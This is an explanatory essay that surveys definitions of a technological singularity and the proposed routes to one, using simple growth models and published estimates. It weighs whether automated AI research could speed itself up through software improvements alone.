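# Which Paths to a Technological Singularity Are Most Plausible?

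## What is a technological singularity, and what would make a path to one plausible?

A technological singularity is a proposed point in history at which superhuman minds, or technology that speeds up its own development, change the world faster than people can follow or predict. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. A technological singularity remains a forecast, and the people who make it don't all forecast the same thing, so a path that leads to a singularity in one sense may not lead to one in another.

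### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He did not record which of them chose the word, and the passage contains nothing about thinking machines. In the sentence before it, von Neumann worries that people may one day lose interest in science.

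The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). People could have a good enough machine design a better one, he argued, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many of them date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, a rapid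 rise in capability that occurs when intelligent systems design still more capable ones.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the current use of "singularity" to a 1983 opinion article by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its best-known statement at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted the von Neumann conversation but thought it concerned normal progress, whereas he considered superhuman minds "the essence of the Singularity". Without them, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating possible outcomes in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would, in his view, exceed our abilities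 by a comparable margin. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's "superhuman" needs a firmer definition, and the usual one is Bostrom's. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition doesn't depend on the material, so a computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue could all qualify. It excludes companies and the scientific community. Although they achieve things no individual can, Bostrom denies that they are intellects, and they do badly at many things a single brain does easily; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example.

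### Three meanings of the word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different claims. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

The accelerating-change school, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology helps to produce more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind. In the strong version, the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to play as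 well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. The intelligence-explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky himself belong, holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process runs into physical limits.

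Yudkowsky complained that people blended the three. Their core claims are broadly compatible, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) past the arrival of superhuman AI to make a prediction for 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and assumes a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break. The strong event-horizon claim also seems too strong on its own, since a weak chess player who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still be quite confident that he will lose.

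Other surveys classify the meanings differently but reach similar results. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings, including a shift to a new form of organisation and the inflexion point at which growth starts to slow, but finds the same three main groupings. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and a core sense between them, which is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity.

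The choice of definition matters because different paths qualify under different meanings. For example, a robotic industry might build more robots and factories, doubling first every few years and then every few months, while the minds running it are never cleverer than a competent engineer. This would be a singularity in the sense of accelerating change, but not an intelligence explosion, since nothing in it becomes more intelligent. Vinge would presumably have classed it as the glut of technical riches. Whether it lies beyond a prediction horizon is debatable, because its owners might well lose track of the industry even though they could understand any single mind in it.

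A programme of human enhancement that produced a few hundred superhuman people over a century would meet Vinge's condition without any visible acceleration. It would become an intelligence explosion only if those people produced cleverer successors, and did so faster than they themselves were produced. A third case is a human civilisation that organises itself so well through computer networks that its research speeds up every year. This might count as accelerating change, but it need not involve a superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

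All of these cases count as a singularity if the term means superhuman minds, self-accelerating technology, or both. But under that definition, two forecasters can give the same odds of a singularity while expecting quite different worlds, so a claim that some path leads to one is incomplete unless we know which sense is meant.

### When does a feedback loop accelerate?

Good's argument doesn't rule out an endless series of improvements that add up to little. Chalmers lays the argument out in steps: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning is supposed to justify the last step. But if one generation of machines gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, halving each time, every machine designs a better machine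 and the total gain never exceeds 20. So it matters how large each gain is relative to the one before, and how long each takes.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a general condition for accelerating growth. A feedback loop exists whenever people or machines can turn a process's outputs into more of its inputs, but a loop alone does not make growth accelerate. Suppose 200 units of accumulated input yield 20 units of output a year, and the process reinvests a tenth of that output. Input then grows by 2 units, or 1%, a year. Once input reaches 400 units, 1% growth takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to keep the same pace. Growth speeds up if output has more than doubled and slows if it has less than doubled.

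The returns to research, written *r*, put a number on this: *r* is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Cumulative input is all the effort so far, added up over time, so 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100 people working for a year. Write $I$ for cumulative input and $A$ for output, such as the level of technology. In suitable units,

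$$A = I^r$$

Doubling $I$ multiplies $A$ by $2^r$, which is *r* doublings. Now close the loop by letting new input arrive in proportion to output, as when AI systems do the research and better systems do proportionally more of it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes that assumption for AI software, with computing power for experiments held fixed. Then

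$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^r$$

Dividing both sides by $I$ gives the proportional growth rate, $I^{r-1}$. When *r* is below 1, this rate falls as $I$ rises, so growth is slower than exponential. When *r* is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, the rate rises with $I$, and each doubling takes only $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. These doubling times add up to a finite total, so $I$ reaches infinity in finite time. The table shows this for a process whose first doubling takes one year.

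| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings of input | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | about 75 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Ten doublings is roughly a thousandfold increase. Growth accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but with *r* at 1.2 it stays close to exponential for the first few doublings. Published estimates of *r* for AI research fall on both sides of 1. The equation assumes that *r* stays constant and that no other input runs short, and both assumptions are open to challenge for any real process.

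For a long stretch of history, the human population grew as if *r* were above 1. According to Davidson and colleagues, it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and also had more ideas about how to grow it. Sandberg reviews a model by the economist Michael Kremer that formalizes this. In the model, technology grows in proportion to both population and existing technology, and population rises until everyone lives at subsistence, so population growth is proportional to the square of population. This is the *r* = 2 row of the table, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. The real doubling times shrank far less regularly, and in the 1970s population growth stopped following this pattern.

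### Why nothing reaches infinity

Chalmers describes the purest case of divergence, a "speed explosion" that he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose each generation of machines, starting with one as able as humans, needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so there would be infinitely many generations within four years.

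Physics forbids this, as Chalmers says. A finite supply of energy is enough to prevent it. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that nothing expands faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth. Matter can also hold only a limited amount of information, which Sandberg puts at around 10^43 bits for a one-kilogram, one-metre system.

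Some economists go further and reject any growth equation that reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg answers that such a model doesn't have to hold forever. It can fit a real process well for a while and then fail as other factors take hold, in which case the infinity marks a coming change of regime. This seems right, and it agrees with Davidson and colleagues. In their account, returns diminish as a process nears its limits, *r* drops below 1, and the period of acceleration turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve. Chalmers adds that human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits, which would leave a lot of room for growth before the curve flattens.

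### Five tests for a path

The equation covers only part of what makes a path plausible. Five questions apply to every proposed route, from self-improving AI to brain implants.

1. Is it technically feasible? A path needs a mechanism that known science allows and some credible sequence of engineering steps. The question is about capacity, not willingness. Chalmers sets aside what he calls defeaters, such as disasters, deliberate prevention or plain lack of interest, and Davidson and colleagues likewise leave regulation out of their estimates. Feasibility can fail for dull reasons. Vinge reported that a minority at a 1992 workshop suspected single neurons of computing far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short of a brain.

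2. How long does one cycle of improvement take? The value of *r* determines whether doublings get shorter, but a loop whose first doubling takes a century will not overwhelm anyone soon. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives AI software the shortest lags, since a cycle there means training a new model, and chip production the longest, since someone has to build a new factory. Biology is slower again. Ten cycles of six months take five years, and ten human generations of 25 years take 250.

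3. Do the gains feed the next cycle? A drug that sharpened researchers' memories would be useful, but unless sharper researchers then found better drugs more quickly, the benefit would come once and stop. Vinge's own sketch of a singularity that fails to arrive turns on this point: computers become very powerful, nobody manages to automate the design work that further gains require, and the performance curves level off. He thought people would probably remember it as a golden age.

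4. How high is the ceiling? A process can accelerate briskly and still stop a little above the best human. The ceiling may also apply to one kind of improvement and not another. Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of doggy life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A path that only speeds up human-level thought might transform research all the same, but it would have to get past that objection to count as superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

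5. Does a faster path overtake it? Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line and eventually passes it, with no acceleration anywhere. One path can overtake another in the same way. A route might be feasible, feed its own gains back and have a very high ceiling, and still lose to something that started later and cycled faster, so nobody can settle this test by studying one path alone. The slower technology may arrive anyway. If a superintelligent AI worked out how to copy human brains, brain copying would exist, but as a product of the singularity and not as the route to it.

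## Which paths have been proposed?

Writers on the singularity have listed from three to eight paths, but they disagree less than a reader might expect from those numbers. Some sort the paths by what would become superhuman, others by the technology involved or by the method for building a mind. Two different lists can therefore describe much the same futures.

### Sorting by what becomes superhuman

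In a 1993 essay, Vinge described four possible paths. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that we could reasonably call the users superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Each entry names a candidate for the superhuman mind, which fits Vinge's view that such minds are the essence of the singularity. He grouped networks and interfaces together as intelligence amplification (IA), which makes people more capable instead of building a separate AI, and he thought it the easier path. He also set a fairly low standard for it. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Even if he was right, such a pair would fall well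 short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

In *Signs of the Singularity*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Vinge (2008) expanded the list to five paths and said he expected some combination of them. He kept AI, interfaces, biology and the Internet, and added Digital Gaia, in which the network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. He had already suggested in 1993 that if networking spread into embedded systems, our artefacts as a whole might seem to awaken suddenly, and his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) include "fine-grained distributed systems" among the possible paths. Unlike the Internet scenario, which includes humanity as a part, Digital Gaia consists of the devices, and Vinge thought its intelligence would be nothing like ours. He expected people to argue over whether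 an Internet singularity had happened, but thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would become palpably strange.

Two years later, Vinge (2010) changed the list again in *The Technological Singularity*, naming four paths: AI, IA, computer networks plus humanity, and Digital Gaia, which he now called clear-cut and credible. He dropped biology, remarking that in this context biological life "doesn't have legs". He described the remaining paths as concurrent and interacting, and asked what would follow if most or all of them succeeded. He compared this to the Cambrian explosion, when many complex life forms appeared relatively suddenly about half a billion years ago, and wondered whether the first new minds to arrive would block the rest.

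The paths on these lists also differ greatly in speed. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes Vinge's 2008 essay, in which he imagines a research group trying variations on a general theory until one experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. Such a fast transition fits the AI scenario well but is hard to imagine in the biomedical one, where drugs take time to act on the body and children from genetically altered embryos have to grow up.

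Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also sorts paths mainly by what becomes superhuman. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists his five routes as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer. A brain-computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Unlike Vinge, Bostrom lists emulation separately and includes human organisations alongside computer networks.

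According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an illustrated guide to the book, Bostrom thought AI and emulation could lead to full superintelligence, improved human biology might give a weak form of it, and brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to give it at all. Part of his case against interfaces is that more data flowing into a brain would do little good unless someone also upgraded the neural machinery that interprets it, which is almost the whole brain. An implant that could do this interpreting would amount to a human-level AI. At that point the interface path would have become the AI path, and the AI would work just as well outside the skull.

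A commenter on the guide replied that for a while computers would be able to do only some of what a brain does, and that a hybrid of the two would be superior during this period. Bostrom seems right about the eventual outcome, but if the commenter is right, interfaces could still matter before then.

### Sorting by technology or by method

In *Reinventing humanity*, a 2006 article, Ray Kurzweil wrote that three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, would bring about the singularity in the first half of this century. Nanotechnology means engineering at the scale of molecules, and robotics, as he uses the word, includes AI. His forecast depends more on the general rate of progress than on any one machine. He estimated that the twentieth century's achievements would have taken about 20 years at the pace of 2000, and that the twenty-first century would bring about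 20,000 years' worth of progress at that same pace. For someone who believes in such a trend, it may not matter much which field produces the first superhuman mind.

A field of technology becomes a path only when someone explains how it would raise intelligence. Geneticists, for example, could cure diseases for a century without making anyone more intelligent. Once Kurzweil's followers give that explanation, his three fields cover most of what is on the other lists. In the same issue of IEEE Spectrum as Vinge's article, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described Kurzweil and his colleagues as expecting superhuman AI to come either from faster progress in AI itself or from more biological means, such as brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering, and brain scans detailed enough to emulate.

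Chalmers considers the narrower question of how people might first build an AI at least as intelligent as an average human, and he discusses four methods. Programmers could write the whole program by hand, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world. They could emulate a brain neuron by neuron. They could evolve a population of programs through variation and selection. Or they could build an initial system with a learning algorithm and expose it to the right environment, which is machine learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. In 2010 Chalmers doubted only the first method, writing the program by hand.

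Chalmers then asks which methods are *extendible*, meaning that people could easily improve them to produce greater intelligence. His argument that human-level AI will lead to AI that surpasses every human depends on the first human-level AI coming from an extendible method. If it does, then by definition somebody will soon be able to improve the method and build a more intelligent AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, better sex does not make our babies geniuses. Emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because once a copy of a brain is accurate enough, a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Hand-written programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution probably are extendible, because people can nearly always find ways to improve software.

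Chalmers allows that emulation might still speed progress toward a singularity. Emulated brains could run on faster hardware or in large clusters, researchers could modify them, and studying them could teach us how thinking works. But in each case something besides copying a brain has to raise the intelligence, which is a good reason to treat emulation separately from other AI paths.

Extendibility is a weaker condition than the feedback in an intelligence explosion. It requires only that somebody can improve the method, whereas an explosion requires the method's products to make the improvements. Breeders improved racehorses for generations without this feedback, since people made all the improvements.

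In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom gives a second list of paths, which is closer to Chalmers's than to the one in his own book. It includes four ways to build machine intelligence: borrowing principles from the brain (which he calls neuromorphic AI), working from mathematics, searching by brute computational force, and emulating a brain. A fifth, indirect path begins by enhancing people, who would then build the machines sooner. Only emulation and improved human biology appear as separate entries on both of Bostrom's lists. The book covers what might become superintelligent, and the article covers ways people might get to a superintelligent machine. Bostrom did not expect much from the crudest kind of brute force. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a quick calculation in the book that puts rerunning evolution on computers out of reach for a century, unless someone finds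 a more efficient way to do it.

Hutter (2012) observes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that most proposed paths involve software running on increasingly powerful hardware. He lists uploaded minds that are then improved, traditional reasoning and planning programs, agents that learn from experience, self-evolving systems, and an awakening of the Internet, which he equates with Digital Gaia. He doubts that drugs or genetic engineering could produce a singularity, because of physical and biological limits.

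This doubt is less serious than it sounds because Hutter defines a singularity so strictly. His definition requires some observable quantity to undergo infinite change in finite time, and he concedes that physics probably rules this out for computers too. He still accepts computers as a path because today's machines are so far from the physical limits that reaching them would be a reasonable approximation. His case against drugs and genes is therefore that brains have much less room to grow than computers do. He may well be right, but enhancement could still produce people who are superhuman in Vinge's sense.

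Hutter thinks brain implants and interfaces are a viable path only temporarily. In his view, an augmented brain might undergo an intelligence explosion, but the explosion would occur in the artificial part, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous. Chalmers similarly suspects that any enhancement that keeps a biological core is "at best a first stage", because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits.

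### Means, end states and five routes

Some entries on these lists describe a means of reaching a singularity, and others describe an outcome. *Re: Paths to the Singularity* (Bradbury, 2000), a half-joking reply on a mailing list, mixes the two freely. Its eight paths include AI by design, nanotechnology, a growing population that produces ever more scientists and engineers, a gift of technology from superintelligences who take pity on us, and the stock market "going ballistic". AI by design is a method and nanotechnology is a field, but a runaway stock market would presumably be a symptom of a singularity that had already begun.

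The serious lists have a milder form of the same problem. A network that "wakes up" is an outcome, with no account of how it would happen. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil forecasts "an intimate merger" of human and machine intelligence, with tiny robots throughout our bodies and brains. Several routes could lead there, including implants that improve step by step and an AI that arrives first and then designs the robots. Kurzweil also predicts that machine intelligence will match ours within 25 years and then soar past it, so much of the progress toward the merger seems to depend on AI. The distinction between an outcome and the means of reaching it matters because we need a specific means before we can ask how long one cycle of improvement takes, or whether its gains contribute to the next.

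We can group the entries in these lists by their means into five routes: software that improves software; physical automation, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories; brain emulation; human enhancement through biology or implants; and networks of people and machines. A dash in the table means that a list has no separate entry for that route.

| List | Software | Physical automation | Emulation | Human enhancement | Networks |
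|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | "Awake" computers | — | — | Biology; intimate interfaces | Networks that "wake up" with their users |
| Kurzweil, 2006 | Robotics, which includes AI | Robotics and nanotechnology, in part | — | Genetics; nanotechnology in the brain | — |
| Vinge, 2008 | AI | — | — | Biomedical; interfaces | Internet; Digital Gaia |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Direct programming; machine learning; artificial evolution | — | Brain emulation | Brain enhancement | — |
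| Hutter, 2012 | Reasoning programs; learning agents; self-evolving systems | — | Mind uploading | Drugs and genetic engineering, which he doubts | Awakening of the Internet |
| Bostrom, 2014 | AI | — | Whole brain emulation | Biological cognition; interfaces | Networks and organisations |

A few of the placements are debatable. Digital Gaia doesn't need to include people, so it could go under software. Interfaces go under enhancement because the device extends one person, but it could also link that person to a network.

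Physical automation is nearly absent from these proposals, probably because most of these writers were looking for superhuman minds, which an industry doesn't need in order to expand. Hutter comes closest to including it when he distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which ever more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. The outward explosion needs factories that keep multiplying. Physical automation still deserves a column because it could bring a singularity in the sense of accelerating change.

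### Do many paths make a singularity likelier?

In 1993 Vinge wrote that the variety of possible ways to reach the singularity was another reason to be confident it would happen. In 2010 he called the breadth of relevant projects one of the strongest arguments for it, and said that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on them, many without knowing they were part of the enterprise. Bostrom makes a similar argument, according to *SRG 4*, the reading group's next summary: having many possible paths should make us more confident that we will reach superintelligence eventually.

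The arithmetic behind this is simple if the routes are independent. Let route $i$ have probability $p_i$ of succeeding. The chance that every route fails is the product of the individual chances of failure, so

$$P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If five routes each have a 20% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. But if the routes are perfectly correlated, they all succeed or all fail, so the chance is 20%, the same as for a single route.

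Real routes presumably fall in between. Suppose that all five need some common condition, and that once it holds they succeed or fail independently. If the condition has a 50% chance of holding, each route must have a 40% chance given the condition to keep its overall chance at 20%. The chance of at least one success is then 46%. If the condition has only a 25% chance of holding and each route's overall chance is still 20%, the chance of at least one success drops to about 25%, only five percentage points more than a single route would give.

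The result also depends on how finely you divide the routes. Someone who splits software into three methods and gives each of them 20% now has seven routes and a combined chance of 79%, without any new evidence. Unlikely routes add little, even when they are fully independent. For example, one route at 20% and four at 2% each give a combined chance of 26%.

One commenter on the reading-group summary objected to Bostrom that "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." He thought only digital minds (AI and emulations) had a realistic chance of becoming much more intelligent than anything that exists now. Another participant answered that a team of humans with better and better AI has no upper limit. The reply was that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. If so, the network route adds little as an alternative to AI, because it would stall when AI stalled.

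Computer hardware is the most obvious shared dependency. Vinge said that three of his four original possibilities, all except biology, depend on better hardware. Emulation does too, since a computer has to run the model after the brain is scanned. If chips stopped improving far short of what these routes require, that would hold back software, emulation and networks. It would affect biological enhancement least because, as Vinge noted in 2008, that route uses computers only indirectly, to analyze biological data.

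Nearly all the routes also assume that intelligence can rise far above the human level. Chalmers considers two ways this could be false, though he finds neither very plausible. Humans might already be as intelligent as any system can be, or we might be at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. The first possibility would rule out every route to superhuman minds. The second would mainly block the routes that start from a human brain, and a machine of quite different design might avoid it. Physical automation could still work in either case, because its robots need only be competent.

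An intelligence explosion also depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, AI, emulations and enhanced humans would all face the same diminishing returns. All three routes could also be blocked by what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as disasters and lack of interest. Like Chalmers, Hutter considers lack of interest the most likely defeater, though not very likely.

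Having several paths does offer some protection if one fails. Brooks suggested that computation may not be the right metaphor for what the brain does. Vinge admitted that this could be a "showstopper" if we are badly wrong about the nature of thought, but he replied that research relevant to the singularity covers much more than formal computation. His reply is fair, since a drug that improves memory would work whether or not remembering is a kind of computing. The failure of one path might even help another, for example if disappointed AI researchers moved to brain emulation and brought their funding.

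Partial success on one route can also advance another. Bostrom expected work on brain emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced a working copy of a brain, and he expected enhanced humans to make faster progress in computer science. These effects raise the chance of a singularity by making AI more likely. Anyone who has already included them in the odds of AI can't count them again as a separate path.

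Biological enhancement shares the fewest dependencies with the other routes to superhuman minds, so a given chance of success by this route raises the combined odds more than the same chance by another. But Hutter doubts this route, Chalmers expects other systems to overtake it, and Vinge had dropped it from his list by 2010, which weakens the many-paths argument.

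## Could AI research speed itself up through software alone?

Software that improves software has the shortest cycle of the five routes. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so there is some direct evidence about how well this works. The narrow version of the question is whether progress would keep speeding up, and for how long, if AI systems took over all the research at an AI company and the company never got another chip.

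### One turn of the loop

In this debate, "software" covers anything that gets better performance out of the same hardware. Forethought includes training algorithms, synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate), refinements after the main training run, and ways for a finished model to use more computing power when it answers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, add the design of neural networks and scaffolding, the ordinary programs around a model that let it use tools and carry out long tasks.

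Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and a model that can do every research job. It uses some of the chips to run thousands of copies of the model as researchers. One copy studies the results of earlier experiments and proposes a change to the training algorithm. Another writes the code. The company then trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and a third copy compares them. Most changes fail this test. The company uses the few that pass to train the next full-sized model on the same chips, and that model takes over the research.

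The new model does the next round of research better than its predecessor, and if it also needs less computing power to run, more copies fit on the same chips. Research effort therefore grows without more hardware. Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought, which makes it the main delay in the loop. Fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on an existing model) takes much less time, so some gains arrive sooner.

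Eth and Davidson expect progress to jump as soon as AI can do all of the work of AI research. They argue that shortly afterward, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human AI researchers today. Whether progress keeps accelerating after the jump or slows again depends on *r*, the returns to research.

### How large is *r* for AI software?

Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They take the rate of improvement from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and approximate effort by the number of human researchers in the field. For example, if programs came to need 1/64 as much computing power for the same result while cumulative effort grew 16-fold, efficiency would have doubled six times and effort four times, so *r* would be 6/4, or 1.5. In the real data, they find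 that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1.

A common objection to the software loop is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy improvements first. They do get harder, but the method already accounts for this, since the historical record reflects how much harder they became over that period. The growing difficulty would block an explosion only if it pushed *r* below 1, and the historical record doesn't settle whether it does. Forethought cites estimates of *r* by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, that range from 0.8 to 3.5 depending on the domain. Forethought's own estimate, which adjusts for several things, including kinds of progress other than efficiency, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating on its own.

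The central estimate of 1.2 is only just above the threshold, and the range extends well below it, so the odds that the true value exceeds the threshold seem about even. Someone could also accept the historical estimates but argue that new ideas will get harder to find more steeply from now on. This is hard to refute with past data. It will certainly happen eventually, as software nears its limits, so it matters how far away those limits are.

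Forethought estimates that the limits of software efficiency are about 12 orders of magnitude away. It assumes that the first AI as capable as top human experts will take 10^29 arithmetic operations to train. A human brain learns what it knows with roughly 10^24, so software could become five orders of magnitude more efficient just by matching the brain. Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that another seven might be possible. It estimates that all 12 would equal about four jumps the size of the one between OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

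The five orders of magnitude are based on an existing example, the brain, although the calculation leaves out evolution's part in preparing the brain to learn. The other seven have no such example. If only the first five are right, there is still room for a 100,000-fold gain.

### How fast would the loop run?

The previous table of doubling times counted doublings of research input. For software it is more natural to count doublings of efficiency, the output. Since $A = I^r$, one doubling of efficiency needs $1/r$ doublings of cumulative input, and each doubling of efficiency takes

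$$q = 2^{\frac{1}{r} - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes time $T$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T \times \frac{1 - q^n}{1 - q}$$

except when *r* is exactly 1, where every doubling takes $T$.

This calculation assumes a first doubling time of three months, Forethought's figure for how quickly effective training compute has recently doubled. That figure includes growth in hardware, so a company with fixed chips would start more slowly, but an automated workforce would make it start faster. Three months is a round number between the two. Twelve orders of magnitude is about 40 doublings.

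| *r* | Each doubling, relative to the one before | First 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | All 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 4,500 years | longer than the age of the universe |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 13 years | more than 100,000 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | under 8 months | under 8 months |

All five values lie within Forethought's range. At its central estimate, software would go from its present efficiency to its estimated limit in a little over two years, and the last doubling would take about a day. If *r* is 0.7, progress would be much slower. Most of the difference comes late, though. The first four doublings take about 10 months if *r* is 1.2 and 12 months if it is 1, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. During the first year of an automated research programme, people might not be able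 to tell whether progress would become explosive.

Progress could also be very fast for a while with *r* below 1, even though it would be slowing throughout. In a later analysis, Forethought put the chance that a software explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. Part of the speed comes from the initial jump. For example, suppose *r* is 0.9 and automation makes research five times faster at the start. The first doubling then takes 0.6 months instead of three. Each later doubling takes 8% longer than the one before, but 12 doublings still fit into a year, when they would have taken three years at the old pace.

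### Training time, experiments and stubborn tasks

The calculation assumes that every discovery immediately makes the AI researchers better. In practice, a discovery doesn't improve them until the next model is ready. If *r* is 1.2 but the company can replace its AI researchers only every three months, the same 40 doublings take about four and a half years instead of 27 months. Growth still accelerates, because each new model is a bigger improvement than the one before.

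Eth and Davidson reply that training times need not stay fixed. Algorithms have become more efficient in the past, and a company can use greater efficiency to train the same model in less time instead of a better model in the same time. After ten doublings of efficiency, for example, a company could use two to cut a three-month training run to about three weeks, leaving eight for a more capable model. Giving up two doublings for speed seems worthwhile, so training time seems likely to slow the loop but not stop it.

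Experiments are a more serious problem. Automated researchers can think of a million ideas, but they have to test them, and tests use the chips. Let research effort depend on both thinking, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$:

$$E = L^a C^{1-a}$$

The exponent $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how much thinking contributes. Call $R$ the returns when thinking and experiments grow together. If only thinking grows, the returns are smaller:

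$$r = aR$$

So if $R$ is 2, the loop accelerates when $a$ is 0.6, because *r* is then 1.2, and slows down when $a$ is 0.4, because *r* is then 0.8. Forethought's estimate of 1.2 is meant to measure the returns to thinking alone, so it already allows for the fixed supply of experiments. But during the years the data cover, companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

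Even this formula may be too optimistic, since it assumes that more thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Suppose a project takes a human team five days, two for planning and coding and three for waiting while an experiment runs. If AI reduced the first two days to nothing, the project would still take three days, and the team would work only 1.67 times as fast. More and cleverer researchers could choose better experiments, but at some point they would still have to wait for the results.

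Eth and Davidson answer that experiments now need less compute too. If software efficiency doubles, researchers can run twice as many experiments of a given size on the same chips. If this were the only factor, the number of experiments would grow along with the amount of thinking, *r* would rise to the full $R$, and the bottleneck would disappear.

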